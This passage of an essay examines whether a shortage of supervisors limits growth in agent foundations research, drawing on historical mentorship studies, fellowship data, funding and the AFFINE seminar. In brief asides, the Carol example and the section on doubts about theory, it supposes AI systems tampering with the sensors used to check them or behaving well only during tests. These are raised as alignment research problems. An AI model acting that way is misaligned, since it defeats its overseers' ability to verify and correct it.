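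He then compared students before and after 1933 in the departments that lost professors with students in those that did not, using only the changes in quality and in the student–faculty ratio that the dismissals had caused. Raising a department's quality by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely departments differ) had large effects:

| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of one standard deviation |
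|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

This is strong evidence that the quality of senior people affects how newcomers do, and does not merely attract better ones. It depends on the assumption that the affected departments would otherwise have followed the same course as the rest, which Waldinger checked against the years before 1933. However, his measure covers a whole department. Students at Göttingen lost lecturers, seminars and contacts along with supervisors, and his figures don't separate the harm caused by each loss. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), the students whose careers suffered most were those whose supervisors had been highly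 cited, which suggests that losing the supervisor caused much of the harm.

Established mathematicians seem to need the people around them much less. In a companion study of scientists, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that professors' productivity depended on the quality of their co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked, but not on the quality of their local department. If theorists are similar, Demski can work well on his own in Grand Rapids, but a newcomer who moved there without access to him would struggle.

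In the growth model, two mediocre supervisors may therefore be worse than one excellent one. Fellows with worse supervisors are probably less likely to become supervisors themselves, and those who do would train others less well. Growth of 20% a year is much less attractive if each generation of supervisors is weaker than the last.

### Does it matter how many students the supervisor has?

Waldinger also estimated the effect of the student–faculty ratio, and Times Higher Education reported that he had ruled out the loss of professors and the resulting higher ratios as the only causes of the harm. He concluded that countries should concentrate doctoral training in large programmes at a few excellent universities. In agent foundations, that would mean sending as many newcomers as possible to the two or three best theorists.

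But the ratio in his study is a poor guide to a supervisor's workload. Waldinger counted all the mathematics students in a department three years before each doctorate, and only about 8% of mathematics students went on to take one. Most of the rest became schoolteachers. He reasonably avoided counting only doctoral students, because their number itself depends on how good the department is. But this means his ratio mostly measures how crowded the lectures were. A professor can lecture to 80 people almost as easily as to 40, while reading draft theses takes more time with each added student.

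A closer match comes from the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whom. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960 and counted how many students each one trained over a career (their "fecundity"). Mathematicians with more students also published more, and members of the US National Academy of Sciences had far more students than other mathematicians.

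The mathematicians who had the chance to supervise throughout their careers trained about ten students on average, while the others averaged about 0.5. If a doctorate takes three years and a career lasts thirty, ten students means supervising about one at a time. Some mathematicians supervised many more, and records from the period may have gaps, but three at once would have been a heavy load by this standard.

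To find out whether supervisors pass on their habits, Malmgren and colleagues generated 1,000 shuffled versions of the family tree in each of two ways. In every version each mathematician kept their graduation date and number of students, but students who had graduated in the same year swapped supervisors. The real tree differed from the shuffled ones in three respects:

- Supervisors who trained fewer than three people had students who went on to train 37% more than expected.
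- Supervisors who trained ten or more had students who trained 29% more than expected, if those students graduated in the first third of the supervisor's career.
- Students who graduated in the last third of such a supervisor's career trained 31% fewer than expected.

Malmgren and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the pattern. The first is attention. Supervisors with few students may put more into each, and busy ones may put in less as the years go by. If so, *s* should not be constant in the model, because taking more fellows would lower each one's chances. The second is selection. Ambitious students may seek out future stars early, while less ambitious ones arrive once the star is famous. Shuffling the tree can show that the pattern is not due to chance, but it cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

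These figures are also hard to use for a time budget, because lifetime totals are a poor guide to how thinly a supervisor's attention was spread in a given month. Someone who trained twelve students over forty years may never have had more than two at once, while someone who trained two may have had both in the same year. The encouraging result for young supervisors covers only people who would eventually train at least ten students, and nobody knows in 2026 which new supervisors of agent foundations will do that.

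Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, measured the load more directly, though in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. For each researcher, they counted how many people the same supervisor had trained within five years of the researcher's own graduation, then compared the largest quarter of groups with the smallest. They counted researchers as surviving in academia if they had at least one student of their own within 25 years, which is very close to the meaning of *s* in the growth model.

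In the 1990s, people from big groups were 30 to 40% less likely to survive in this sense than people from small ones. Those who did survive had more students and more citations than survivors from small groups. Big laboratories may weed people out early, or give the survivors better connections. Xing and colleagues used matching to rule out some other explanations, but they could not assign students to groups at random.

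Even on these figures, a larger group can produce more supervisors overall. If one supervisor takes twice as many fellows as another, and each fellow is 35% less likely to become a supervisor, the larger group still produces 1.3 times as many future supervisors (2 × 0.65). A programme that cares only about growth should keep adding fellows until one more would lower the expected number of future supervisors. The fellows would prefer the small group, since each has only one career to risk. The programme would also have to pay twice as many salaries to get 30% more future supervisors.

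### When supervisors leave

In the model, new arrivals soon replace a supervisor who leaves. German science recovered far more slowly from its losses. *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* (Waldinger, 2012) compares the dismissals of scientists with Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its staff reduced a department's output by 0.21 standard deviations in the short run, about four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings. Bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost staff were still producing less almost fifty years later. Losing star scientists did the most damage.

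One reason may be that good scientists attract other good scientists, so a department that loses its best people finds it harder to hire. But the expelled mathematicians continued to work, many of them in the United States, so mathematics as a whole kept much of what Germany lost. A small field can survive a closure the same way if its people find somewhere else to go. MIRI's theorists mostly stayed in the field in 2024, and Demski is supervising again. But three of the eight theorists in the narrow count had worked there, so one decision disrupted more than a third of the field in a summer, a risk that a steady rate of 10% a year doesn't capture.

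### Three years and ten weeks

How much of this applies to a fellowship depends on how closely it resembles a doctorate. In both, a senior person helps a newcomer choose a problem, reads their drafts, and writes a recommendation letter for their next position. Waldinger remarks that German professors' letters from the period are strikingly similar to modern ones.

A German doctoral student took courses for four or five years and then worked on a thesis for about three. A ten-week fellowship is about a fifteenth as long as the thesis alone, and Dovetail's fellows spend more than half of it catching up on concepts the German student would have learned in lectures. A fellowship resembles the first few months of a doctorate, when the student is reading and has not settled on a problem. A supervisor is unlikely to change a student's lifetime chance of a professorship by 10 percentage points in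 those months, so Waldinger's figures should not be read as estimates for fellowships.

On the other hand, a German doctoral student could turn to other professors. The typical department had six or seven in mathematics, who largely agreed on what a good theorem was, and students commonly changed universities. A fellow in a single-supervisor stream has nobody else who can say whether a definition is worth pursuing. The supervisor's quality could matter more per week than it did in Göttingen, even if its total effect over ten weeks is smaller.

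The German records are most useful as a check on the share of fellows who become supervisors. Only 19% of the 690 doctoral students became full professors, as did 25% of those from the ten best departments. Becoming a full professor takes more than being able to guide a newcomer, and it depends on vacancies. Even so, a share of 10% after ten weeks of training looks optimistic compared with 19% after seven or eight years. Fellows who do become supervisors will mostly get there through further study, so the calculation should also include a delay of several years. If 5% of fellows become supervisors and each needs three further years, long-run growth falls to about 3.5% a year, and the four people now supervising in the narrow field would take about twenty years to become eight.

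## What does the shortage do to theory fellowships, and is it the main limit?

Agent foundations, narrowly defined, has around a dozen supervised places at a time, because four theorists each take about three newcomers. With so few places, supervisors have to be selective, and they tend to set small problems. Some newcomers who want to do theory end up doing something else. More supervisors would help with all of this, but scarce funding, scarce jobs and doubts about theory also keep the field small.

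### Places and applicants

Altair accepted three of the 14 people who applied to Dovetail's first fellowship, or 21%. Most AI safety fellowships are much harder to get into. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing on hiring in the field, puts the acceptance rate of many research fellowships below 3%. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that a programme in Cape Town accepted about 1% of applicants. The available figure for MATS is hearsay from an applicant, yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*.

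| Programme | Subject | Places | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail, 2024–25 | Agent foundations | 3 | 21% |
| MATS, winter 2026 | All tracks, including theory | – | 5–8% (hearsay) |
| Cape Town fellowship | Cooperation among AI systems | 10 | About 1% |
| Many research fellowships | AI safety in general | – | Under 3% |

Acceptance rates are a poor measure of the shortage of supervisors. By that measure, agent foundations would have the mildest shortage in the table, but Dovetail was a new group that few people had heard of, which probably reduced the number of applicants. Altair also noticed two clusters among his applicants: people already committed to agent foundations, and people applying to anything connected with AI. Large programmes presumably attract many more of the second kind, which lowers their acceptance rates without making a place harder to win for a serious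 candidate. Serious candidates also apply to several programmes. Someone with a 3% chance at each of five would have a 14% chance of getting into at least one, if the decisions were independent.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. If the four narrow supervisors each take three fellows once or twice a year, they train 12 to 24 people, or roughly 0.5–1% of the total. By McAleese's count, agent foundations has only 1.3% of technical safety researchers. By this rough measure, agent foundations trains slightly less than its share of newcomers.

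Adding cohorts doesn't necessarily add supervisors. To expand capacity, MATS (2026) has moved from two fellowships a year to three, and its first autumn cohort started on 28 September. Demski, who also had fellows in the summer, runs that cohort's only agent foundations stream.

### Who gets a place

Vanessa Kosoy requires applicants for the 2026 summer fellowship at Principles of Intelligence to have a strong background in mathematics and to have proved original, non-trivial theorems. She strongly prefers people who have written at least one academic paper or something comparable. She doesn't ask for formal credentials, but says her typical applicant is a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science. Applicants should be seriously interested in alignment and at least considering a long career in it.

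These requirements are reasonable for a ten-week programme on a difficult mathematical theory, but they mean that Kosoy's fellows have already learned from somebody else how to find a proof and write it up. A supervisor with unlimited time could teach a gifted undergraduate both skills.

Dovetail sets a lower bar. Dovetail (2025) invited anyone from enthusiastic undergraduates to postdocs, and asked for mathematical maturity instead of particular knowledge because nobody is an expert in agent foundations. But it needs people whose interests are close to its own, and Altair turned down some of his first applicants for this reason. *Research Fellowship (2026)* was also restricted to people based in the UK, whom the previous round had only preferred. That previous round was funded by a British government agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

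A physics student in Toronto who is good at mathematics but has never proved a new theorem might want to work on how an agent should reason about copies of itself. She would not meet Kosoy's requirements, and Dovetail's location rule would exclude her. Demski might take her if he has a place and she has the philosophical skill he looks for. If she wanted to work on experimental AI safety instead, she could apply to dozens of mentors.

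Choosing carefully also takes up supervisors' time. Dovetail's 2025 applicants went through a 20-minute interview, an hour-long interview, a project proposal for which Dovetail paid them £200, and another hour-long interview about the proposal. Each finalist therefore had two hours and 20 minutes of interviews. With nine finalists for six places, a leader who attended every interview would spend 21 hours on them, more than the 15 hours a week a theorist with their own research might be able to spare for supervision.

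MATS openly relies on selection. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024) explains that the necessary skills usually take years to develop, while the program's research phase lasts ten weeks. MATS therefore finds it more reliable to pick applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner from scratch. This makes it harder to tell what fellowships achieve. MATS reports that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but people who were nearly ready when they arrived might have done so anyway.

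### MATS's two rounds of interviews

The most direct evidence that supervisors are the limit comes from interviews that MATS conducted in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He concluded that a lack of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones holds back AI safety organisations' growth, even when they have money. Each senior researcher can guide only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers.

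In his account, organisations respond by hiring very selectively. They want people who can set their own direction and contribute at once, and a bad hire would do serious damage. So they rely heavily on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on the word of a colleague they trust. A professor's ordinary reference counts for little because, as one complaint went, every professor says their students are brilliant. The problem is circular for newcomers, because organisations hire people who no longer need supervision, and newcomers need supervision to reach that point.

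Teichman's report covers technical AI safety as a whole, with a smaller number of interviews on governance, and doesn't single out agent foundations. Teichman makes clear that it is a synthesis of impressions, and it doesn't give the number of interviewees who held each view. MATS, which chose the organisations, is a mentoring programme and asks for donations at the end of the report, so it benefits if people believe that mentoring is what the field lacks. The finding may still be right, and it fits the time budget for a single theorist, in which reading and checking drafts soon fills the available hours. Teichman also reports an exception to his thesis: some larger organisations had people who could have supervised new staff, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

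The 2024 round of interviews gave less support to the idea that supervisors are the limit. In 31 anonymous interviews of 30 minutes to two hours, yams and colleagues investigated a claim they kept hearing, that a lack of research leadership holds AI safety back, and found it only partly accurate. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there skill at managing people often mattered more than deep insight.

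yams and colleagues sort researchers into three types. Connectors develop new theories and research agendas, Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from them, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. Most organisations in 2024 wanted Iterators. Small organisations had usually formed around one Connector's vision and had little use for a second. One interviewee said that there were already many people with ideas, and that most of the ideas weren't very good.

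In 2025 organisations still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical ones expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. This is weak evidence of a trend, because both rounds are summaries by people at MATS, and Teichman told a reader that he had not formally checked how the 2024 findings had held up. Even if Connectors do become more valuable, theorists in agent foundations might not benefit, because most Connectors, as yams and colleagues define them, can design and run experiments. According to a footnote in the 2024 report, there are few opportunities for people doing theoretical research that isn't tied to current AI methods.

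### Projects that fit into ten weeks

At Principles of Intelligence, Kosoy's fellows learn her theory from a reading list and video lectures, then choose a project from a list. In a typical project, a fellow explains an idea already in the theory in more detail or more rigorously, perhaps proving some basic results. These projects are about as hard as those she used to give her MATS fellows.

Dovetail's 2025 advertisement gave six examples of projects:

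- extend a theorem from an information theory paper, so that it covers several time steps or measures utility instead of entropy;
- solve an open problem that John Wentworth and David Lorell had posed about natural abstractions;
- write an explanation of a 1983 theorem about dynamical systems;
- find a more plausible set of goals under which Richens and colleagues' result still holds;
- make progress on formalising the idea that human values are fragile;
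- review the differences between utility functions and the rewards used in reinforcement learning.

Four of the six projects start from a published theorem or existing literature, and the open problem comes with a suggested starting point. Only the project on fragile values has the fellow find a definition where none exists, though Dovetail says most of its research requires this.

Small projects are a sensible choice for beginners, and Cifuentes's paper shows that extending a theorem can produce something new. But a fellow who works through a supervisor's list of problems gets little practice choosing them, and the supervisor learns little about whether the fellow can. Some of Teichman's interviewees complained that three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. This matters more for theory than for a field with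 plenty of senior people, because future supervisors have to be independent researchers.

The shortage of supervisors is only part of the reason why fellowships are short. A longer one would in fact get more research out of the same supervisor, because each new fellow needs about six weeks of onboarding. Suppose a theorist always has three places, and the working year has 50 weeks:

| Length of fellowship | Fellows a year | Research weeks per fellow | Research weeks in total |
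|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| 25 weeks | 6 | 19 | 114 |
| 50 weeks | 3 | 44 | 132 |

Lengthening a fellowship from ten weeks to 25 almost doubles the research done in the same number of supervised weeks. But the supervisor tries out six people instead of 15, and may miss the best one. Funders also have to commit more money to each person before anyone knows how good they are.

Extensions are one way around this. Dovetail treats its ten-week fellowship as a long work trial and keeps some fellows for up to a year. Kosoy may offer exceptional fellows a further paid fellowship at CORAL, if there is money. MATS reports that in recent cohorts about 80% of the fellows who applied for an extension got one. That figure covers all seven MATS tracks, however, and experimenters usually have more to show after ten weeks than theorists do.

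### Alice, Bob and the easier problem

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth argues that short programmes push people away from the hardest problems even if nobody intends it. He imagines two newcomers who go through something like MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for technical governance. Bob has some toy results, which he and his funders see as progress, so he carries on.

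Funders can easily see that a researcher has produced something, but they can't easily see whether it will ever matter. Wentworth thinks this has led most of the field to choose problems because they are easy.

A small calculation shows how fast such a process could work. Suppose half of a cohort picks hard problems and half picks easy ones. In each funding round, people on hard problems have a 10% chance of visible output, and people on easy problems have a 60% chance. Funders renew 80% of people with output and 20% of people without. Then 26% of the people on hard problems get renewed (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), compared with 56% of the people on easy ones. After three rounds, people on hard problems make up only 9% of those who remain, even though nobody has changed their views.

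Supervisors can slow this down by vouching for unfinished work. If vouching raised the renewal rate for people without output from 20% to 50%, people on hard problems would still make up 32% after three rounds. All these numbers are illustrative.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies this, for example by saying that the easier version is a useful step. A supervisor who had spent years on the problem might be able to show her where to start.

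However, Wentworth thinks the problem is that the field recruits the wrong people, mainly through student clubs, rather than that it lacks supervisors. In his view, progress on the core problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He has tried training people without that background and decided that nothing replaces years of technical study. If he is right, extra supervisors would mostly help people who had already done that study.

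A MATS representative replied to the post and disputed its account of recruitment, saying that only about 20% of fellows in the previous four or so programmes had been undergraduates, about half were working professionals, and student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants. This is good evidence against Wentworth's claim about who joins, at least at MATS, but it doesn't address his argument about funding.

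Other critics questioned whether Alice was right to leave. Nobody has proved that eliciting latent knowledge is hopeless or that debate is a dead end, and she may have given up at the first serious obstacle. Theorists also disagree about which problems are hard, so most of them must be wrong about something. One critic guessed that researchers had wasted as much effort by sticking to doomed agendas as by choosing easy problems. Selection for visible output at least weeds out the doomed agendas.

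Another exchange concerned a physics doctoral student who wanted to work on alignment and feared that MATS would steer him towards easy problems. One person told him he would lose little by doing a useless project there, since he was doing no alignment research anyway. Another replied that it would use up his motivation and surround him with people who expected a certain kind of work, during and after the programme. In its reply, MATS defended the value of mentors and of peers who criticise one's ideas, but accepted that fellows shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early and that some should have one or two years of funding to explore.

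A few newcomers said they recognised the pattern. One had spent months chasing papers and would have stopped sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. This testimony shows that the pressure exists, but not how many would-be theorists it has moved into experiments. Wentworth's example is imperfect, since Alice leaves for governance and debate is itself partly a theoretical idea. The best evidence of a push towards experiments is that MATS decided after its 2024 interviews to favour Iterators because they are easier to identify, train and place in jobs.

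### Money

Supervision probably limits how many people can start in agent foundations in a given summer, but it is a weaker explanation for why so few stay. The growth model assumes that each supervisor takes three fellows a year, 5% of fellows become supervisors and 10% of supervisors leave each year. The number of supervisors then grows by 5% a year. Doubling either the number of fellows per supervisor or the share of fellows who become supervisors raises growth to 20%, but the second may need no more supervision.

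Altair wrote after his first fellowship that the quality of his applicants had amazed him, and that he really wished he had more funding to give out. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* also shows that by mid-February he had spent less than half of his $60,000 grant, because the fellows worked fewer hours than he had planned. More money would have let him keep people longer, or hire them full-time for a year as he hoped to. But he was already struggling to follow four projects, so a fifth and sixth fellow would have had even less of his attention.

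With the ARIA grant, Dovetail then took on more fellows but also a second leader, so the number of fellows per leader barely changed.

Money can also free up time for supervision. Demski spent part of 2024 on grant applications after MIRI let him go, and Altair has considered leading people instead of doing his own research. A clearer test would offer some theorists money that they could spend only on extra fellows, and offer others a salary that freed ten hours a week. If the first group took more fellows, the limit would be money for fellows, but if only the second group did, the limit would be supervisors' time, which funders could buy.

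Funders willing to pay may still struggle to find someone to assess the work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, too few to look at every promising project. It also guesses that well over half of the philanthropic money comes from a single funder, Coefficient Giving. Probably few grantmakers can judge an unfinished definition in agent foundations, so they need the same senior theorists who are already short of time. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor explains a $25,000 gift to Principles of Intelligence, then called PIBBSS. The donor argues that the programme needs more money because it backs basic research that is unlikely to succeed but might be critical if easier approaches to alignment fail. Funders who want a better chance of success will tend to pass over this work, however many supervisors there are.

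### Jobs afterwards

Theory fellows have very few jobs to move into when they finish. If the field trains a dozen or more people a year, one year's fellows could fill all eight full-time posts McAleese counted. MIRI, once the obvious employer, has left the field.

The wider field may have a milder version of the same problem. McAleese counts 604 technical researchers, growing by about 21% a year, which implies some 130 additional jobs annually, compared with more than 2,000 people completing fellowships. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because his count leaves out most independent researchers and many academics, and some people complete several fellowships. Still, it is hard to see how 80% of all fellows could find long-term work in AI safety, as figures from MATS and a summary covering several programmes suggest. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also treats that figure with caution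 and says the share is probably lower for short or remote programmes.

A lack of jobs means that fewer fellows become supervisors and more supervisors leave, so it can hold the field back even when supervision is excellent. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to follow the fellows whom supervisors judged ready for independent work. If most of them left theory because nobody would pay them, jobs are the limit. If supervisors judged hardly anyone ready, the problem is training or selection. Dovetail and CORAL could collect this information easily, since both keep some of their fellows on. MATS could do the same for its theory track and compare the results with its experimenters'.

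### Suitable people

Perhaps there are enough supervisors for the few people who could do the work. Wentworth's physics postdoc standard, Kosoy's requirements, and the applicants whose mathematics was too weak for Altair all suggest this. Similarly, yams and colleagues suspected that the field was attracting too many inexperienced Connectors.

Two facts about fellowships support this, though neither is specific to theory. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, whereas a shortage of supervisors alone should leave no empty places. At least one fellowship also pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a candidate it later accepts, which would be an odd use of money if good applicants were plentiful.

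But the standard for suitability depends on how much help is available. A supervisor with an hour a week needs someone who can already prove theorems, while one with a day a week can take someone who is still learning. Programmes may also have empty places because they overlooked good applicants. Even the best ways of assessing candidates predict later performance only moderately well, and reviewers who face thousands of applications can spend little time on each.

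A lottery among borderline applicants would help to show whether supervisors or suitable applicants are in shorter supply. If the applicants admitted by lottery did about as well as the ones supervisors had clearly preferred, suitable people would not be scarce, and more supervisors could train more of them. If they did much worse even with generous supervision, the limit would be the supply of suitable people. Agent foundations is too small to run this alone, because with only a few borderline places a year, the lottery would take a decade to show anything. A programme the size of MATS could get a result within a couple of years, though mostly for experimental work.

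Altair's rejections point in both directions, because a more experienced theorist could have helped the applicants who were too advanced for him.

### Do alignment researchers add up?

Nate Soares has claimed that four times as many skilled alignment researchers would not finish the work in a quarter of the time, because newcomers with strong ideas of their own tend to start new lines of research instead of speeding up existing ones. On this view, more supervisors would produce more theorists but not much faster progress on any single approach. The shortage of supervisors could therefore limit the size of the field without being the main limit on what the field achieves.

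Dovetail's first four fellows, with their four projects, fit the description fairly well, though Altair thinks he could have had some of them work together. Kosoy disagrees with Soares, at least about her own theory. She says people could advance it in many directions in parallel and that it needs more researchers. She is recruiting for the theory, which probably makes her more optimistic, but Diffractor and Szűcs have joined her instead of starting their own agendas. Cifuentes likewise built on a theorem that others had proved only months earlier.

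Soares's claim may therefore hold for founders of agendas but not for people who work within one. Publication records could test this. If theorists who trained together mostly cite and extend one another's results, and open problems are solved sooner in agendas with more people, then adding researchers speeds progress, and supervisors who train followers are valuable. If each new theorist's papers mainly cite their own earlier work, Soares is probably right, and extra supervisors would make research more varied, which is useful but wouldn't get any particular theorem proved sooner.

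### Doubts about theory

The remaining explanation is that demand for theorists is low because many people think theory won't help. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* raises this objection to Paul Christiano's attempt to align AI systems with mathematical arguments. It argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, so progress in aligning deep learning systems will probably come the same way. A critic of Wentworth went further and called agent foundations a castle in the clouds, because its models sometimes assume unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between an agent and the world.

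Defenders replied that such assumptions are ordinary in machine learning too. For example, the standard proof that neural networks can approximate almost any function puts no limit on the size of the network. They also argued that agent foundations researchers have tried to solve the problem of the blurred boundary between an agent and its world, while most experimenters ignore it. No one has a well-tested way to predict what a far more capable system would do, either. One organiser of the theory conference that Wentworth had praised considered mathematical research neglected and possibly crucial, but he thought that it might come too late, and that dismissing other people's work would make it harder to win support for theory.

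The history of deep learning is a reasonable argument that most progress on current systems will come from experiments. It is weaker evidence about systems that could defeat the experiments, for example by behaving well only during tests, and those are the systems that agent foundations researchers worry about. How much theory to fund therefore depends partly on how likely one thinks such systems are, and having more supervisors wouldn't resolve that question.

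If doubt about theory were the main limit, rather than a shortage of supervisors, funders would turn down theory proposals even when a respected theorist endorsed them, and strong candidates with an offer from Demski or Kosoy would choose an experimental stream instead. Programmes could record how often each happens. The second would be especially easy to count, because MATS asks applicants to rank streams.

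MIRI's withdrawal is the clearest case so far. Its leaders lost confidence in the work, so they let go of theorists who could have supervised newcomers, which made the shortage of supervisors worse.

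## Can newcomers train one another?

Newcomers could get round the shortage of supervisors by doing some of a supervisor's work for one another. The AFFINE seminar, which ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026, tried this. Its organisers believed that there were too few good mentors, and that learning from a single mentor was a poor way to become an original theorist.

### A month in a Czech chateau

Thirty people took part, most with a good background in science or mathematics. AFFINE gave them a list of topics that seemed likely to matter for aligning systems far more capable than people. Participants would pick a topic, read about it, discuss it, and then teach it to someone else, usually one-to-one. An app collected the reading material and let participants mark the topics they could explain, so someone who wanted to understand quantilizers (a proposed kind of agent that picks at random from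 its better options instead of always taking the best) could find a teacher and book a session.

The organisers ran talks and workshops four days a week, and participants ran their own sessions on two others. Some of the nineteen mentors stayed for the whole month, while others visited or spoke remotely. The organisers wanted participants to spend their time arguing at whiteboards rather than writing papers.

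The plan they had published for donors was more regimented. Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), a crowdfunding page, proposed that about 35 people spend a week rotating through small groups, then two weeks on concentrated technical work in pods of three to five, and finish with presentations. They would show one another what they had learned in structured showcases. The organisers would choose about ten for a year-long fellowship, partly based on how well they helped others learn.

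Several supporters of the plan still saw problems with it. Linda Linsefors, who has run AI Safety Camp, thought stable pods were a mistake. One of the organisers, who goes by plex, had also wanted looser groups. He argued that people doing original research together need to know one another's thinking well, but people learning what is already known should keep switching partners so that each can pass on what they have just learned. In practice, participants learned mostly in one-to-one sessions and at whiteboards, which is closer to what Linsefors had wanted.

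Richard Ngo objected to selecting for "decent team players" because he thought it was a bad way to find outstanding scientists. plex replied that he only wanted to keep out people disruptive enough to block good conversation. Any programme that relies on peer teaching will face this problem, because it needs people willing to explain things, and some of the best theorists may not be.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as TsviBT, worried that the showcases would create publish-or-perish pressure. He suggested giving full credit to a participant who presented a very basic question, described how they had kept thinking about it, and explained why the obvious answers didn't satisfy them. plex answered that participants would normally present a topic they had come to understand, not new research.

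Participants still felt pressure to produce visible results. The organisers had told them that nobody would judge them on output, but they didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Halfway through the month, the organisers called a compulsory meeting and told everyone to stop, because far too much effort was going into visible results. The organisers report that they finally succeeded by telling participants outright that they were there to do ambitious theory, not empirical work or anything they could make much headway on in a month.

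Participants had some reason to be suspicious, because they knew from the call for applications that about ten people might win a further year, so somebody was going to judge them. But the episode is also evidence about whether peers can keep one another's work relevant to alignment, which is one of a supervisor's jobs. Thirty able newcomers drifted towards work that looked productive, and the organisers had to stop them. A participant who praised the meeting thought it had happened only because some of the organisers understood the problem deeply.

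### Nineteen mentors for thirty people

AFFINE had 19 mentors for 30 participants, so it saved senior time only if most of the mentors gave very little of it. If two of them worked 40 hours a week for four weeks and the other 17 gave six hours each, the total would be 422 hours, or about 14 per participant. A supervisor who spends 15 hours a week on three fellows gives each of them 20 hours in four weeks, so on these assumptions AFFINE used about 30% less senior time per participant. If the 17 gave 17 hours each, the saving disappears.

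AFFINE probably did save the scarcest people's time. Of the nineteen, only Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy belong to the narrow count of agent foundations theorists. An hour-long talk takes the same amount of a theorist's time whether three people listen or thirty. In the organisers' composite description of a typical day, Demski speaks remotely about the ways a measure can fail once people aim at it. If he and Kosoy gave five hours each, that was 20 minutes of their time per participant.

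However, the seminar covered only the first stage of a fellowship. In a ten-week fellowship, a supervisor might give each fellow two hours a week during six weeks of onboarding and seven hours a week during four weeks of research. If peers did all the onboarding, the supervisor would save 12 of the 40 hours per fellow, enough to take four fellows instead of three. The other 28 hours go to unfinished research, which AFFINE did not try to teach. Having fellows work on projects in pairs would save about as much time as peer onboarding.

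The Moonshot Alignment Program had less expertise to draw on, and it went badly. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, written by its organiser, describes an attempt to get participants working on the hard part of alignment for up to five weeks. About half of the 298 people who signed up had doctorates, but only about 15 people took part. The organiser blames a late and disorganised start, caused partly by two tasks that needed experience. The organiser could not hand over the judging of applicants to technically skilled teammates, and writing guides to the research topics was much harder than anyone on the team had expected. Newcomers would struggle to write the guides they could use to teach one another.

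### How participants rated the seminar

A month after the seminar, the organisers published the results of a survey:

| Question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Would you recommend AFFINE? | 9.1 out of 10 |
| Effect on your model of the alignment problem | 8.6 out of 10 |
| Long-term effect on your mental state | 8.1 out of 10 |
| Long-term effect on your productivity | 8 out of 10 |
| People from the seminar you are still in contact with | 7.3 |

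These high ratings are weak evidence that the participants learned to do theory. Participants were judging themselves, and after one month the "long-term" effects were predictions. There was no comparison group, and people who have spent a month in a chateau with clever, friendly people would probably rate it highly whatever they had learned. The survey did not measure research, which is reasonable because the seminar discouraged it. A participant who had become more confident but less accurate about the problem could also have answered 8.6. The organisers tell readers not to take the numbers too seriously, though they add that the numbers are really good.

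The number of contacts is more useful because it records something participants did. Someone who leaves with seven people to send a draft to is better off than someone who leaves with none. Participants also said there were more than ten people from the seminar they might ask for a small favour, such as reviewing a post.

AFFINE could have found a comparison group fairly easily. *Applications open for the online wing of the AFFINE* reports that the programme received so many applications that it opened an online version. If a theorist had marked short essays by both groups without knowing who wrote them, the organisers would have learned something about what the month in the chateau added, though people who could travel may have differed from those who couldn't. Some of the thirty participants also wanted careers in governance or public communication, so even a perfect follow-up would find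 fewer than thirty potential theorists. The organisers first saw this mix of career plans as a flaw in a theory seminar and later as a benefit.

### Do supervisors make newcomers deferential?

AFFINE's organisers would want peer teaching even if good mentors were plentiful. They think the usual mentor-newcomer relationship discourages the initiative that future theorists need, and that participants explore more freely when they train one another than when they follow one guide. They also think that explaining an idea forces people to rework it.

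Three years earlier, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) had responded to a similar worry, that fellows might defer to their mentors and stop examining important assumptions. MATS told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how the mentor thinks without taking the mentor's word for it. One month into the in-person phase, each fellow had to write a plan that named the danger their project addressed and explained how the project would help. MATS also housed people from different streams together. Kidd pointed out that fellows had far more contact with one another than with mentors, and that several had changed mentors during the programme.

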